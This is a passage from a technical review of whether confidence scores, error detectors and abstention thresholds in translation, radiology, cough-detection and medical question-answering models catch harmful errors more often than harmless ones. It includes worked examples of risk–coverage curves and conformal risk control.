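| GPT-4o, majority of three verdicts | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The detectors do very well in the last column, but on the 2021 data they roughly match the best system from five years ago, though that system's score of 0.55 comes from a different set of sentences. Chopra and colleagues attribute the difference to subtler changes of meaning in the 2021 data and clearer cues in the other two sets. Disagreement among the 2021 data's labellers may also limit how high any detector can score. The best language models of late 2026 are well ahead of those in the table and might do better.

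These detectors are given instructions or labelled examples that teach them to flag a wrong dose and ignore a clumsy phrase. A translation model that gives its output a log-probability of −0.11 has had no such teaching about which errors matter. A detector can therefore supply information about how serious an error is, which a confidence score lacks. To set a review threshold, a hospital would still need to know how likely the detector is to be right about each sentence, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't include that probability.

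### From planted errors to natural ones

Oksanen studied translations of farm machinery manuals with 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages, each error of one known type. Oksanen trained a small language model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. Before training, the model flagged 19% of the errors, about as often as it flagged unaltered text. After training, it caught 91%.

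| Planted error | Example | Caught by the trained checker |
|---|---|---|
| Removed negation | "must not be connected" becomes "may be connected" | 98% |
| Removed condition | "after cleaning" disappears | 97% |
| Weakened obligation | "must" becomes "should" | 96% |
| Opposite word | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 93% |
| Changed number | 30 hours becomes 300 hours | 85% |
| Changed unit | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 62% |

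The checker caught almost all lost negations, which are hard to find from a sentence average. However, it missed every case where "Nm", the unit for tightening a bolt, became "N", a failure that its average result conceals. Its training examples had included swaps such as millimetres for metres, but not this one. It also caught at least 86% of numbers that were ten times too large, but in one of three training runs it caught only 4% of those that were ten times too small. It had learned the particular changes in its training data better than it had learned to compare quantities in general. A simple program that compares numbers and units caught all of these number and unit errors, but it also raised false alarms on 38% of harmless changes, such as a different way of writing thousands.

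Natural errors come in forms that nobody thought to plant, so detection rates for planted errors are probably too optimistic. In texts about COVID-19 with errors planted by GPT-4o, the average AskQE score was 0.815 for spelling mistakes and 0.496 for changes of meaning, a gap of 0.319. The gap between minor and critical natural errors was 0.032, a tenth of that. The planted comparison was between two extremes, with one change in each translation. The natural passages contained about two errors on average, and a critical one could easily concern a detail that none of the questions covered.

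Some planted errors are unrealistic. One of Oksanen's removed negations produced an instruction to transport people on the machine. Other planted errors may not change the meaning. In Czech and Slovenian, removing the negative prefix from a verb can leave another negative word in place, so the sentence still forbids the action.

Test sets with planted errors usually contain far more errors than real translations do. On a test set that is half errors, a detector that catches 97% of critical errors and wrongly flags 3% of good translations has a Matthews correlation of 0.94, and 97% of its warnings are right. If one translation in a hundred has a critical error, the same detector flags about 97 real errors and 297 good translations in every 10,000, so only about a quarter of its warnings are right.

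Results on real text can be worse than this arithmetic suggests, because human translators rephrase. Oksanen's checker flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages from a published manual, and only one of the 20 differed in meaning from the English. In ten cases, the checker mistook the normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation for a weaker "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the translator had expressed the same restriction differently.

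A more basic flaw of planted errors, when they are used to test a translation model's own confidence, is that the model didn't make them. Suppose a model correctly translates "must not be connected" and gives "not" a probability of 0.97. If a researcher deletes the "not" and has the model score the altered sentence, the word that takes its place can have a probability of at most 0.03, so the score will fall sharply because the model had the sentence right. When a model drops a "not" by itself, it has given the wrong version a high probability, and the score may hardly move. A test on planted errors could therefore make a confidence score look very good at flagging lost negations when it would miss most of those the model produces itself.

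Testing a model's confidence requires errors that the model made itself, graded for harm, and the probabilities it assigned to them. Guerreiro and colleagues have published their model and the labelled translations, so another team could grade the 1,073 ordinary errors for harm and check whether the model assigned lower confidence to the harmful ones.

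## Medical studies that rate the harm of wrong answers

Multiple-choice medical questions make it easier to grade a model's errors for harm, because a doctor can grade every wrong option before any model sees the question. When a model picks a wrong option, researchers compare that option's harm grade with the model's confidence, or with the share of other models that made the same choice.

One question in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome. Ordinary scoring counts the three other options as equally wrong, but a radiologist labelled two of them "high-risk", meaning that acting on them could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. One implies that the baby needs urgent assessment for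 surgery. The third wrong option is a closely related condition that would not by itself change her treatment.

Open-ended answers have no fixed list of errors, so researchers have to grade each answer after the model writes it. When they have thousands of answers, they often use another language model to do the grading, and their results then depend on how accurate its grades are.

### Confident, high-risk errors

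The study put 200 radiology questions to 34 models that anyone can download. It measured confidence by repeated sampling, asking most models each question 20 times. If n is the number of options and H is the entropy of the answers, the confidence is

C = 1 − H / log(n + 1),

where the extra 1 allows for unusable answers. With four options, C is 0.88 if 19 of the 20 answers agree. It is just under 0.80 if 18 agree and the other two match each other.

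The study measured the rate of "dangerous overconfidence", meaning answers that were wrong, high-risk and confident. The main confidence threshold was 0.80, but the researchers also tried others, including 0.95. With 20 samples, confidence can reach 0.95 only if all 20 answers agree, so the rates at that threshold count the high-risk errors that a model repeated every time.

The researchers gave the models either nothing to read before answering, "clean evidence" (a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the correct answer), the same explanation with one distracting sentence added, or a report from agentic retrieval. In agentic retrieval, a program searched the reference site Radiopaedia for evidence on each option and wrote one report for all the models. The last column of the table is the fourth column divided by the third. It is approximate because the researchers counted high-risk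 errors from a single answer and confident ones from the majority of the samples.

| Evidence provided | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk errors with confidence of 0.95 or more | Share of high-risk errors that were this confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 7.5% | 63% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 54% |
| Clean evidence plus a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 60% |
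| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 7.6% | 74% |

Clean evidence cut dangerous overconfidence from 7.5% to 1.4%, mainly by preventing errors. When a model did make a high-risk error, it was still more likely than not to repeat it all 20 times. No hospital could supply such evidence, because the person writing it had to know the answer already.

With agentic retrieval, models made slightly fewer high-risk errors than without any evidence, but they repeated a larger share of them in every sample, so the overall rate of consistently repeated high-risk errors stayed about the same. A misleading report could explain the repetition, because it would push every sample towards the same wrong option. On one neuroradiology question, 10 of the 34 models made a high-risk error without evidence, and 31 did so after reading the report. A hospital that added retrieval and tracked only accuracy would see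 an improvement of nearly five points but miss that the remaining high-risk errors had become harder to catch by repeated sampling.

### Were high-risk errors more confident than other errors?

Those rates leave out lower-risk errors, but the study does report average confidence for all errors and for high-risk errors, and from these it is possible to estimate the average for the rest. Without evidence, 12.0% of answers were high-risk errors and 26.5% were errors of any kind, so high-risk errors made up about 45% of the total. Their average confidence was 87.8%, and the average for all errors was 86.8%. If x is the average for lower-risk errors, then

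0.45 × 87.8 + 0.55 × x = 86.8,

which gives an x of about 86. The table repeats the calculation for three other conditions. In the "maximum context" condition, the researchers filled the model's input with as many retrieved passages as it could hold.

| Evidence provided | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Lower-risk errors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 87.8% | 86% |
| Clean evidence plus a distraction | 98.3% | 88.3% | 86% |
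| Agentic retrieval | 96.8% | 93.0% | 88% |
| Maximum context | 91.6% | 81.4% | 78% |

High-risk errors had higher confidence scores than lower-risk errors in all four conditions, by roughly 2 to 5 points. If that difference is real, flagging answers that score below a threshold would probably catch a smaller share of high-risk errors than of lower-risk ones.

This gap may not be reliable, because the study did not test it for significance and the estimates combine averages over 34 models as if they were one pool of answers. Fifteen of the 200 questions also account for almost half of the high-risk errors that models made without evidence, so a few questions that most models get wrong in the same way could produce the whole gap. The risk grades are uncertain too, because a second radiologist would have rated more than half of the "lower-risk" options high-risk.

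The results differ under a stricter grade, in which the radiologist labelled an option "unsafe" if it directly supported an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation. One such option recommended bypass surgery for a re-narrowed artery without first trying to reopen it from inside. Without evidence, average confidence on unsafe answers was 83.8%, lower than for errors in general. It was also slightly lower with agentic retrieval, but slightly higher in the other two conditions. Unsafe answers were rare, at fewer than four per model without evidence, so these averages could easily move by several points. Still, they suggest that whether confidence is higher or lower on harmful errors depends on how strictly "harmful" is defined.

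This study therefore comes closer than most to providing a comparison of harmful and harmless errors, since readers can estimate both sides from the averages it reports. It doesn't report the share of each group that falls below a confidence threshold. The researchers have published the models' answers and the harm labels, so another team could calculate those shares without running any models.

The researchers draw a stronger conclusion about right and wrong answers, arguing that confidence can't serve as a safety filter. They say it plausibly could only if average confidence were at least 30 points higher on correct answers than on high-risk errors. The gap without evidence was 7 points. But an average gap is a poor guide to how well a score separates two groups. If every correct answer scored 1.00 and every error 0.93, the gap would also be 7 points, and a threshold of 0.95 would separate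 them perfectly. The stronger evidence is that 63% of high-risk errors got the highest possible score, because no threshold can separate those errors from correct answers with the same score.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

*ERRORQUAKE* shows that models of equal accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are. The same may be true in the radiology results, where Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B each got about 12 of the 200 questions wrong when given clean evidence plus a distraction. Three of Qwen's errors were high-risk, compared with eight of Llama's. With so few errors this could be chance, but a hospital that compared the two models on accuracy alone would have no reason to check for such a difference.

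Without evidence, the same two models' errors differed much more in confidence than in severity. Each model got about 40 questions wrong, of which 16 were high-risk for Qwen and 18 for Llama. At the main threshold of 0.80, six of Qwen's high-risk errors were confident, compared with 16 of Llama's. A reviewer who checked every answer below 0.80 would have caught about ten of Qwen's high-risk errors but only about two of Llama's.

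That makes Qwen's score look far more useful, but it doesn't show that the score separates harmful errors from harmless ones. Qwen may change its answers more often on all questions, including those it gets right. The reviewer would then have a long list of answers to check, and the dangerous ones would be no easier to find. Testing this would require the share of Qwen's lower-risk errors that fell below 0.80, and the same share for its correct answers.

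### Agreement among models

Another kind of confidence score is the share of models that choose the most popular answer when several are asked the same question. Farajiamiri and colleagues measured this share with 34 models on the 169 radiology questions whose wrong options doctors had graded for severity. The models answered once from memory and once after reading a report that a retrieval program had written for each question.

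Agreement among the models separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. The clearest figures come from the 104 questions with four options, because the analysis ignored the fifth option on the other 65. Typically, 85% of the models chose the most popular answer when it was correct, compared with 58% when it was wrong. The study's effect size for this difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, or about 0.89 after the models had read the reports. Both AUROCs are rough because only 12 to 14 of the most popular answers were wrong.

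The models rarely agreed strongly on a wrong answer. Farajiamiri and colleagues looked for questions on which at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right. They found one when the models answered from memory and three after the models had read the reports. On 11 questions, the models agreed more after reading the reports, but their most common answer was wrong.

Farajiamiri and colleagues had the data to compare harmful errors with harmless ones, but they never report whether models agreed more or less on high-severity wrong options than on low-severity ones. They describe the 572 items graded for severity as incorrect model outputs, but the test has exactly 572 wrong options. The severity figures therefore describe the test rather than the errors models made, and a dangerous option counts the same whether no model or 30 models chose it.

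Comparing only the most popular answers would provide too little data, because about a dozen would be wrong and only three of those might be of high severity. Individual answers would provide more data, since the 34 models gave 5,746 answers from memory and about 1,500 were wrong. But many of those wrong answers come from the same few questions, and the low agreement between graders would make any difference harder to detect.

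The two radiology studies also aren't independent, because these 169 questions make up most of the 200 in the study of dangerous overconfidence. That study tested agreement on a smaller scale by letting three models vote. In one group (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1), the majority answer was wrong on 29 questions when the models answered without evidence. On 14 of these, all three models chose the same wrong option. Fifteen of the 29 errors were high-risk, and the group's average confidence was above 0.80 on all 15. The study doesn't report the group's confidence on the errors that weren't high-risk, so it may have been just as high on those.

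### Answers to patients' questions

Many patients can now read their own radiology reports online, and some ask a chatbot to explain them. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested how well GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this, using 2,000 generated questions that a patient might ask about 200 real reports. Each model answered every question twice, with and without the patient's details, such as age and insurance, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

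Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored all 12,000 answers. A score of 3 meant accurate and complete, 2 meant ambiguous or incomplete, and 1 meant inaccurate or containing a clinically significant error. In one answer that scored 1, GPT-4o mini told a patient that there were "no serious fractures", although the report described four broken ribs.

Shin and colleagues report that 88.4% of the answers with the lowest score had a confidence of 8 or more, and call this a profound calibration deficit. They don't give the matching figure for milder errors, but it can be estimated from the share of each model's answers that were both confident and scored 1 or 2. For GPT-4o mini, this share was 16.0% of 4,000 answers, or about 640. Subtracting the 106 confident answers that scored 1 leaves about 534 that scored 2, out of 536 answers with that score.

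| Model | Score 1, confidence of 8 or more | Score 2, confidence of 8 or more (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 7 of 7 (100%) | 193 of 195 (99%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 106 of 113 (94%) | 534 of 536 (almost 100%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 of 26 (62%) | 212 of 232 (91%) |
| All three | 129 of 146 (88%) | 939 of 963 (98%) |

On these figures, the models were less confident on their worst errors than on their milder ones. Flagging answers with a confidence below 8 would catch about 12% of the worst errors and 2% of the others. The headline figure of 88.4% is therefore compatible with a score that flags harmful errors more often than milder ones, but nobody could rely on that score because it would still miss about seven in eight of the worst errors. The threshold catches few errors because the models gave a confidence of 8 or more to roughly 99% of all their answers, right or wrong.

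Even this modest result is shaky, because the study gives two different totals for answers with the lowest score, 146 and 131. Most of the discrepancy is in the counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the largest apparent effect. If 131 is the right total and 129 of those answers were confident, the confident share is 98% and the difference disappears.

Gemini's grades are a bigger problem, because human reviewers overturned most of its low scores. Radiologists checked a random sample of 1,200 answers, and a panel of four settled the final scores after reading Gemini's reasons. Gemini had given 17 of these answers the lowest score. The panel agreed on three, raised three to a 2, and rated the other 11 accurate and complete. Of the 104 answers Gemini had given a 2, the panel rated 88 accurate. The panel gave five answers the lowest score, including two that Gemini had rated accurate.

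If the sample is typical, most of the "safety-critical errors" in the 88.4% were answers that the radiologists would have accepted, and high confidence in those answers is not a fault. In that case, comparing worse errors with milder ones largely means comparing two groups of mostly good answers, which shows very little about harm. Even with better grading, the scale would be an imperfect measure of harm, because an incomplete answer that omits a new blood clot can be more dangerous than an inaccurate one about the size of a cyst.

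This study can be made to pass the comparison, but its grades are too unreliable to trust the result. A better test would have the radiologists grade all of the roughly 1,100 answers that Gemini scored 1 or 2, along with a sample of those it passed. This would take no more work than the check they have already done.

### False alarms and missed coughs

Each study so far has used a single confidence score for every kind of error. A study of cough detection suggests that this may be part of the problem. Doctors can use the number of coughs per day to follow diseases such as asthma, and a wearable microphone can count them. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used 12,161 recordings to test several ways to tell when an existing cough detector was wrong.

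One of these was the method that Glushkova and colleagues used on translation scores, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off. Uncertainty measured across these runs averaged 0.57 for correct verdicts and 0.45 for wrong ones, the reverse of what a useful measure would show. When Solkhan and colleagues kept only the half of the verdicts with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy fell from 78% to 60%. The detector often misclassified speech or an unfamiliar noise as a cough, and did so consistently whichever parts were switched off.

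Recalibrating the probabilities helped more. Combined with a new decision threshold, it raised accuracy on the most confident half by over 11 points. But the detector became only slightly better at telling coughs from other sounds, and about 40% of its reported coughs were still false alarms.

Distance worked best for these. Just before the detector gives its verdict, it represents each recording as a list of values, f(x). Solkhan and colleagues measured how far this list was from the lists for coughs that the detector had correctly identified in a separate set of recordings:

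D(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)).

Here μ is the average list for those coughs, and Σ measures how much the values vary and how they vary together. A recording can be far from every known cough even if the detector classifies it as a cough with very high confidence. The average distance was 63 for false alarms and 45 for real coughs, and distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold that kept 90% of the correctly detected coughs, the distance check removed about two-thirds of the false alarms.

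The same distance also helped find missed coughs. Among recordings that the detector had labelled "not a cough", those close to the known coughs were more likely to be real coughs, with an AUROC of 0.82. A large distance therefore makes an error more likely when the label is "cough" but less likely when it is "not a cough", so flagging all large distances would find the false alarms and overlook the missed coughs.

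A separate check for each verdict makes it possible to treat the two errors differently. Solkhan and colleagues consider a confident false alarm worse than a missed cough, because it distorts the trend a doctor is reading, whereas a missed cough is only a lost data point. A doctor who wants early warning of an asthma attack might disagree, since coughing can increase several days beforehand. Either could set one rejection threshold for "cough" verdicts and another for the rest. But they would have to set the thresholds again for new recordings, because a threshold that gave an F1 of 82% on one half of the data gave only 34% on the other.

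The study doesn't show whether confidence scores flag harmful errors differently from harmless ones, because it doesn't grade the harm of individual errors. It sorts errors by type and argues for which types are more harmful. The two AUROCs don't answer the question either. Each compares one type of error with a different set of correct verdicts, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.82 doesn't mean that false alarms are easier to catch.

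### When severity is really a matter of error type

A 2026 fault-injection study planted clinical faults and asked language-model judges to detect them. The judges did better on the most harmful faults, by 0.16, with an uncertainty interval from 0.07 to 0.24. Since the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it arose mainly because many of the most harmful faults were dose errors.

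An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose judges detect 90% of wrong doses and 50% of omissions, however much harm either would do. If wrong doses make up 60% of the most harmful faults and 20% of the rest, with omissions making up the remainder, the detection rates are

most harmful: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74
other faults: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.58.

The difference is 0.16, although the judges in this example do not respond to harm. They are good at spotting wrong numbers, perhaps because a dose outside the usual range stands out, and wrong numbers happen to be common among the worst faults. A judge that responded to harm would also detect a tenfold overdose more often than a rounding error, and a missing allergy more often than a missing hobby.

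The fault-injection study meets the simple standard of flagging a larger share of harmful errors than harmless ones, and it is the only one of these studies to do so with an interval that excludes zero. A hospital that faces the same mix of faults would benefit whatever the cause of the difference, but the benefit wouldn't carry over to a different mix. If omissions made up 80% of the most harmful faults and only 40% of the rest, the same invented judges would detect 58% of the most harmful faults and 74% of the others, a disadvantage as large as the original advantage.

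The result also concerns detection by a separate judge. As with planted translation errors, the system under test didn't make these mistakes itself, so the result doesn't show whether its confidence is high or low when it writes a wrong dose.

Error type could equally explain the small gap in the study of dangerous overconfidence. The radiologist labelled 39% of the options high-risk in the group of questions that are nearly all about diagnosis, but 23% in another group, where more than half are about technical matters such as physics. If models tend to be more confident when they name a disease than when they answer a physics question, high-risk errors will look more confident on average, even if harm has no effect on confidence within either kind of question. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare high-risk and lower-risk errors on questions of the same type,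 and preferably on the same question, as with the newborn girl's three wrong diagnoses.

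## Abstention tests with unequal error costs

A hospital that sends only a system's low-confidence answers to a doctor uses selective prediction. The system answers when its confidence score exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, usually by referring the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. Abstention is meant to make the remaining answers safer, but most tests count all errors equally, regardless of how much harm each would do.

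### Fewer errors, almost the same harm

A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the answered cases at each level of coverage. To draw one, a researcher sorts the outputs from highest to lowest score and recalculates the error rate after adding each one. The table below does this for ten invented outputs, where a wrong dose costs 100 and any other error costs 1.

| Score | Output | Result | Coverage down to this row | Error rate | Average harm per answer |
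|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Ordinary phrase | Correct | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.98 | Ordinary phrase | Correct | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.97 | Dose | Wrong | 30% | 33% | 33.3 |
| 0.95 | Ordinary phrase | Correct | 40% | 25% | 25.0 |
| 0.93 | Ordinary phrase | Correct | 50% | 20% | 20.0 |
| 0.90 | Ordinary phrase | Correct | 60% | 17% | 16.7 |
| 0.80 | Ordinary phrase | Wrong | 70% | 29% | 14.4 |
| 0.72 | Dose | Correct | 80% | 25% | 12.6 |
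| 0.65 | Ordinary phrase | Wrong | 90% | 33% | 11.3 |
| 0.60 | Ordinary phrase | Wrong | 100% | 40% | 10.3 |

If the system answers everything, 40% of its answers are wrong. If it abstains on the four outputs with the lowest confidence scores, the error rate drops to 17%. But the three errors it avoids would each cause 1 unit of harm, and the one that remains causes 100. Total harm falls only from 103 to 100, and the average harm per answer rises from 10.3 to 16.7 because nearly the same total is divided among six answers instead of ten.

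With the same four abstentions, the system could do much less harm by passing both doses and the two lowest-scoring phrases to a person. It would still answer six outputs and get one wrong, so the ordinary curve would be the same at 60% coverage, but the average harm would fall from 16.7 to 0.17.

Coverage can have weights too. Each case gets a weight w for how serious an error in it would be, whether or not the answer is right, and then

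weighted error rate = (total w of wrong answers) / (total w of all answers given)

weighted coverage = (total w of all answers given) / (total w of all cases).

In the example, a limit of 20% on the ordinary error rate allows 60% coverage. With weights of 100 for doses and 1 for phrases, the same limit allows the system to answer only the first two phrases, which make up about 1% of the weighted total.

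### Re-weighting medical image questions

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied this weighting to five general-purpose models that answer questions about medical images. They sorted 41 types of question into three tiers of harm, weighted 1, 3 and 9. On one dataset, for example, judging image quality is in the lowest tier and diagnosing disease is in the highest. A language model drafted the tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician did.

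The table gives the highest coverage each confidence method could reach with an error rate of at most 20%, pooled over the five models. SLAKE contains questions about X-rays and other scans, and GMAI-MMBench contains multiple-choice questions from many medical specialties. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct when asked to judge that answer. BICR and InternalInspector are small networks trained on the models' internal values.

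| Confidence method | SLAKE, equal weights | SLAKE, weights 1/3/9 | GMAI-MMBench, equal weights | GMAI-MMBench, weights 1/3/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 34.6% | 19.9% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| P(True) | 29.5% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average log-probability | 25.1% | 12.1% | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| InternalInspector | 23.8% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average token entropy | 22.2% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.4% |

Weighting errors by harm roughly halved the attainable coverage on SLAKE but hardly changed the ranking of the five methods. A hospital choosing among them by ordinary error rates would have picked the same method as with harm weights, but would have badly overestimated how much work the system could take over. Even the weighted figures are upper limits, because the researchers picked each threshold using the same answers they tested it on.

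Coverage on SLAKE dropped for two reasons. Answers to high-harm questions made up 14.9% of all answers but only 5.3% of those that BICR let through, so giving them more weight would have lowered coverage from 34.6% to about 28% even at the same threshold. The rest of the drop comes from the stricter threshold needed to meet the weighted error limit.

The same shares allow an estimate of how often BICR flagged answers in each tier. On SLAKE, about 88% of the answers to high-harm questions fell below the equal-weight threshold, compared with 53% of the answers to low-harm ones. The average log-probability showed the reverse order on GMAI-MMBench, where 88% of high-harm answers and 93% of low-harm ones fell below the threshold. These figures cover correct and wrong answers together, so they don't show which errors the thresholds caught.

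Question difficulty probably explains the reversal. On SLAKE, the models answered 79% of low-harm questions correctly and 43% of high-harm ones. On GMAI-MMBench, they did better on high-harm questions, answering 50% correctly compared with 38% of low-harm ones. A score that tracks difficulty will also seem to track harm when the high-harm questions are the harder ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume this in advance, since it depends on the dataset.

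### When borderline cases are cheap

In some tests the cost belongs to the individual case instead of its type. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, studied classifiers that choose between two labels, and gave the highest costs to the most clear-cut cases. For online comments that several people had judged as toxic or not, the cost of a wrong label was

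cost = |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|.

A vote of ten to none gave a cost of 2.40, and a vote of six to four gave 0.34. For high blood pressure, the cost was the reading's distance from the cut-off of 130, so misclassifying a patient with a reading of 180 had 50 times the cost of misclassifying one with a reading of 131. The other datasets were photographs of turkeys with possible injuries, photographs of wild and cultivated plants, and synthetic data.

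Kang and Mussmann divided the cost of the wrong labels by the total cost of all cases. This cost-weighted error was lower than the ordinary error rate on all five datasets. For toxic comments, it was 1.8% with one simple classifier, against an ordinary error rate of 5.3%, because most of the mistakes were on comments that the human judges had disagreed about. When the classifiers abstained on their least confident cases, the cost-weighted error generally fell further on every dataset.

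This result seems to contradict the ten-item example because the costs in this study favour plain confidence. A classifier tends to be confident and correct about cases that are clear to people. In this study, those are also the high-cost cases, so abstaining on doubtful ones leaves mostly high-cost cases with correct labels. A mumbled drug dose is both ambiguous and dangerous, but this scheme would give it a low cost because people would disagree about it. The same is true of a veiled threat that splits the judges six to four. Kang and Mussmann warn that low agreement may reflect who the judges were, for instance if few belonged to the group a comment insulted.

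The results also do not show whether abstention removed more harmful errors faster than less harmful ones. Cost-weighted error can fall even when nearly all the errors removed are less harmful ones, provided that the remaining cases are mostly answered correctly and are ones where a mistake would do more harm. To test this, researchers could grade harm separately from ambiguity, then compare abstention by confidence with abstention by expected harm at the same coverage.

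Kang and Mussmann also tried using the costs during training, so that a classifier would give more weight to cases with high error costs. No method helped consistently on the real datasets. On the plant photographs, weighting by cost increased the cost-weighted error at every level of coverage. They suggest the likely reason is that costs are hard to learn when little in the input predicts them. The same difficulty would affect a developer trying to train a confidence score that reflects harm.

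### Conformal risk control

The methods so far measure what a threshold did on past cases. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that should keep average loss below a limit on future cases, whatever the confidence score is like. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version that a hospital could run as follows:

1. Collect labelled cases that nobody used to build the system, and record the system's score for each.
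2. Give each output a loss between 0 and 1. The loss must have a maximum, or a single rare disaster could outweigh any amount of test data.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the average loss of the outputs that the system would release.
4. Add a safety margin for the chance that the test cases were unusually easy.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which the average plus the margin stays within the limit, or release nothing if no threshold passes.

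With R as the average loss on n released outputs and δ as the accepted chance of failure, the simplest margin gives

R + √(log(2/δ) / 2n) ≤ limit.

Suppose that 500 test outputs pass a threshold, their average loss is 0.04, and the hospital accepts a 10% chance of failure. Adding the margin of 0.055 to the average loss gives 0.095, so the threshold meets a limit of 0.10. Trying many thresholds on the same data needs further precautions, such as a larger margin.

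The margin is worth having because error rates on new questions often exceed the limit without it. In the medical image tests, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also set thresholds for single models without a margin, choosing the lowest threshold that met a 20% error limit on the test cases. The error rate on new questions then exceeded the limit in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 with a margin. However, the margin reduced coverage, and at a limit of 5%, no threshold passed for any combination of model, dataset and method they tried.

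Only step 2 has to change to account for the severity of errors. Dividing the costs in the ten-item example by 100 gives a loss of 0 for a correct output, 0.01 for a harmless error and 1 for a wrong dose. Kotte's own experiments use losses that count mistakes without weighting them by severity. When the task is to find names in a text, for example, a missed name counts the same whatever it refers to.

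A severity loss needs a lot of data, however. A limit of 0.5 on average harm per answer becomes 0.005 on the new scale. With the simplest margin, a hospital would need about 60,000 released test outputs to meet that limit, even if all of them were correct. Kotte tests a better margin, which shrinks when losses vary little and reduces the number needed to about 1,400.

Kotte also calculates the least a system must abstain. If the average loss with no abstention is μ, the limit is α and the largest possible loss is M, then

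share abstained ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

Each case the system abstains on can remove at most M from the total. For a 72-billion-parameter model that finds names in news reports, μ was 0.24, so meeting a limit of 0.10 required abstaining on at least 15.6% of the texts.

The same formula shows how much a better ranking could reduce abstention when harm is unequal. In the ten-item example, with harms on their original scale, μ is 10.3 and M is 100. For a limit of 0.5, the minimum abstention rate is about 10%, or one output in ten. A score that ranked the wrong dose last would achieve this, since the other nine outputs have an average harm of 0.33. With the ordinary confidence scores, the system has to abstain on eight of the ten.

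### A safe average with an unsafe group

Even when the loss accounts for severity, the guarantee applies only to the average. For example, 1,000 released outputs might include 950 ordinary phrases with an error rate of 4% and 50 doses with an error rate of 60%. The overall error rate would be 6.8%, which meets a limit of 10% even though most of the doses are wrong. Under the severity loss, the wrong doses make up 99% of the total loss, but the average loss is still only 0.03 because doses are rare, so a hospital with a limit of 0.05 would see no violation.

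The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. If the hospital opened a clinic where doses made up 20% of the outputs, the average loss would rise to 0.12, even though the system would handle each kind of output as well as before.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of shift on school science questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's confidence. They set thresholds using equal numbers of each, with an error limit of 10%, then tested those thresholds on a mixture in which half the questions were hard. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the limit across 500 random splits of the data.

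| Model | One threshold for all questions | Separate threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Separate thresholds solved the problem for two of the three models but helped Gemma less because its scores ranked its answers poorly. Since the groups were based on the same scores as the thresholds, Salem and colleagues repeated the test with a different model judging difficulty. The single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

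The experiment groups questions by difficulty, so it doesn't test harm. The same calculation would work for a group of doses, and the thresholds would limit errors in that group if the hospital could tell which outputs were doses. A stricter version, which requires every group to meet the limit at the same time, reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Small groups are also hard to certify, because showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of released doses are wrong would require about 600 released doses in the hospital's test data, with no errors.

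### Protecting the rare, costly class

Another kind of conformal method gives a set of possible labels instead of one answer. The threshold is chosen so that the set includes the true label in, say, 90% of cases. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts on it; otherwise, it passes the case to a person.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 datasets, each with a common and a rare label. The rare label was usually the one that mattered, such as fraud, a tumour or a failing truck part. With a single threshold, the prediction set included the rare label in only 30.5% of the cases where it was true. For truck failures, which made up 1.7% of the records, the figure was 0.8%. A system could miss all of those failures and still be right about 98% of the time, so meeting the overall target of 90%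 did not ensure that the prediction sets included the rare label when it was true.

Singh and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each label, so that the sets for 90% of the rare cases had to include the true label. That share rose to 92.2%, but the system passed 38.3% of cases to a person, up from 12.5%.

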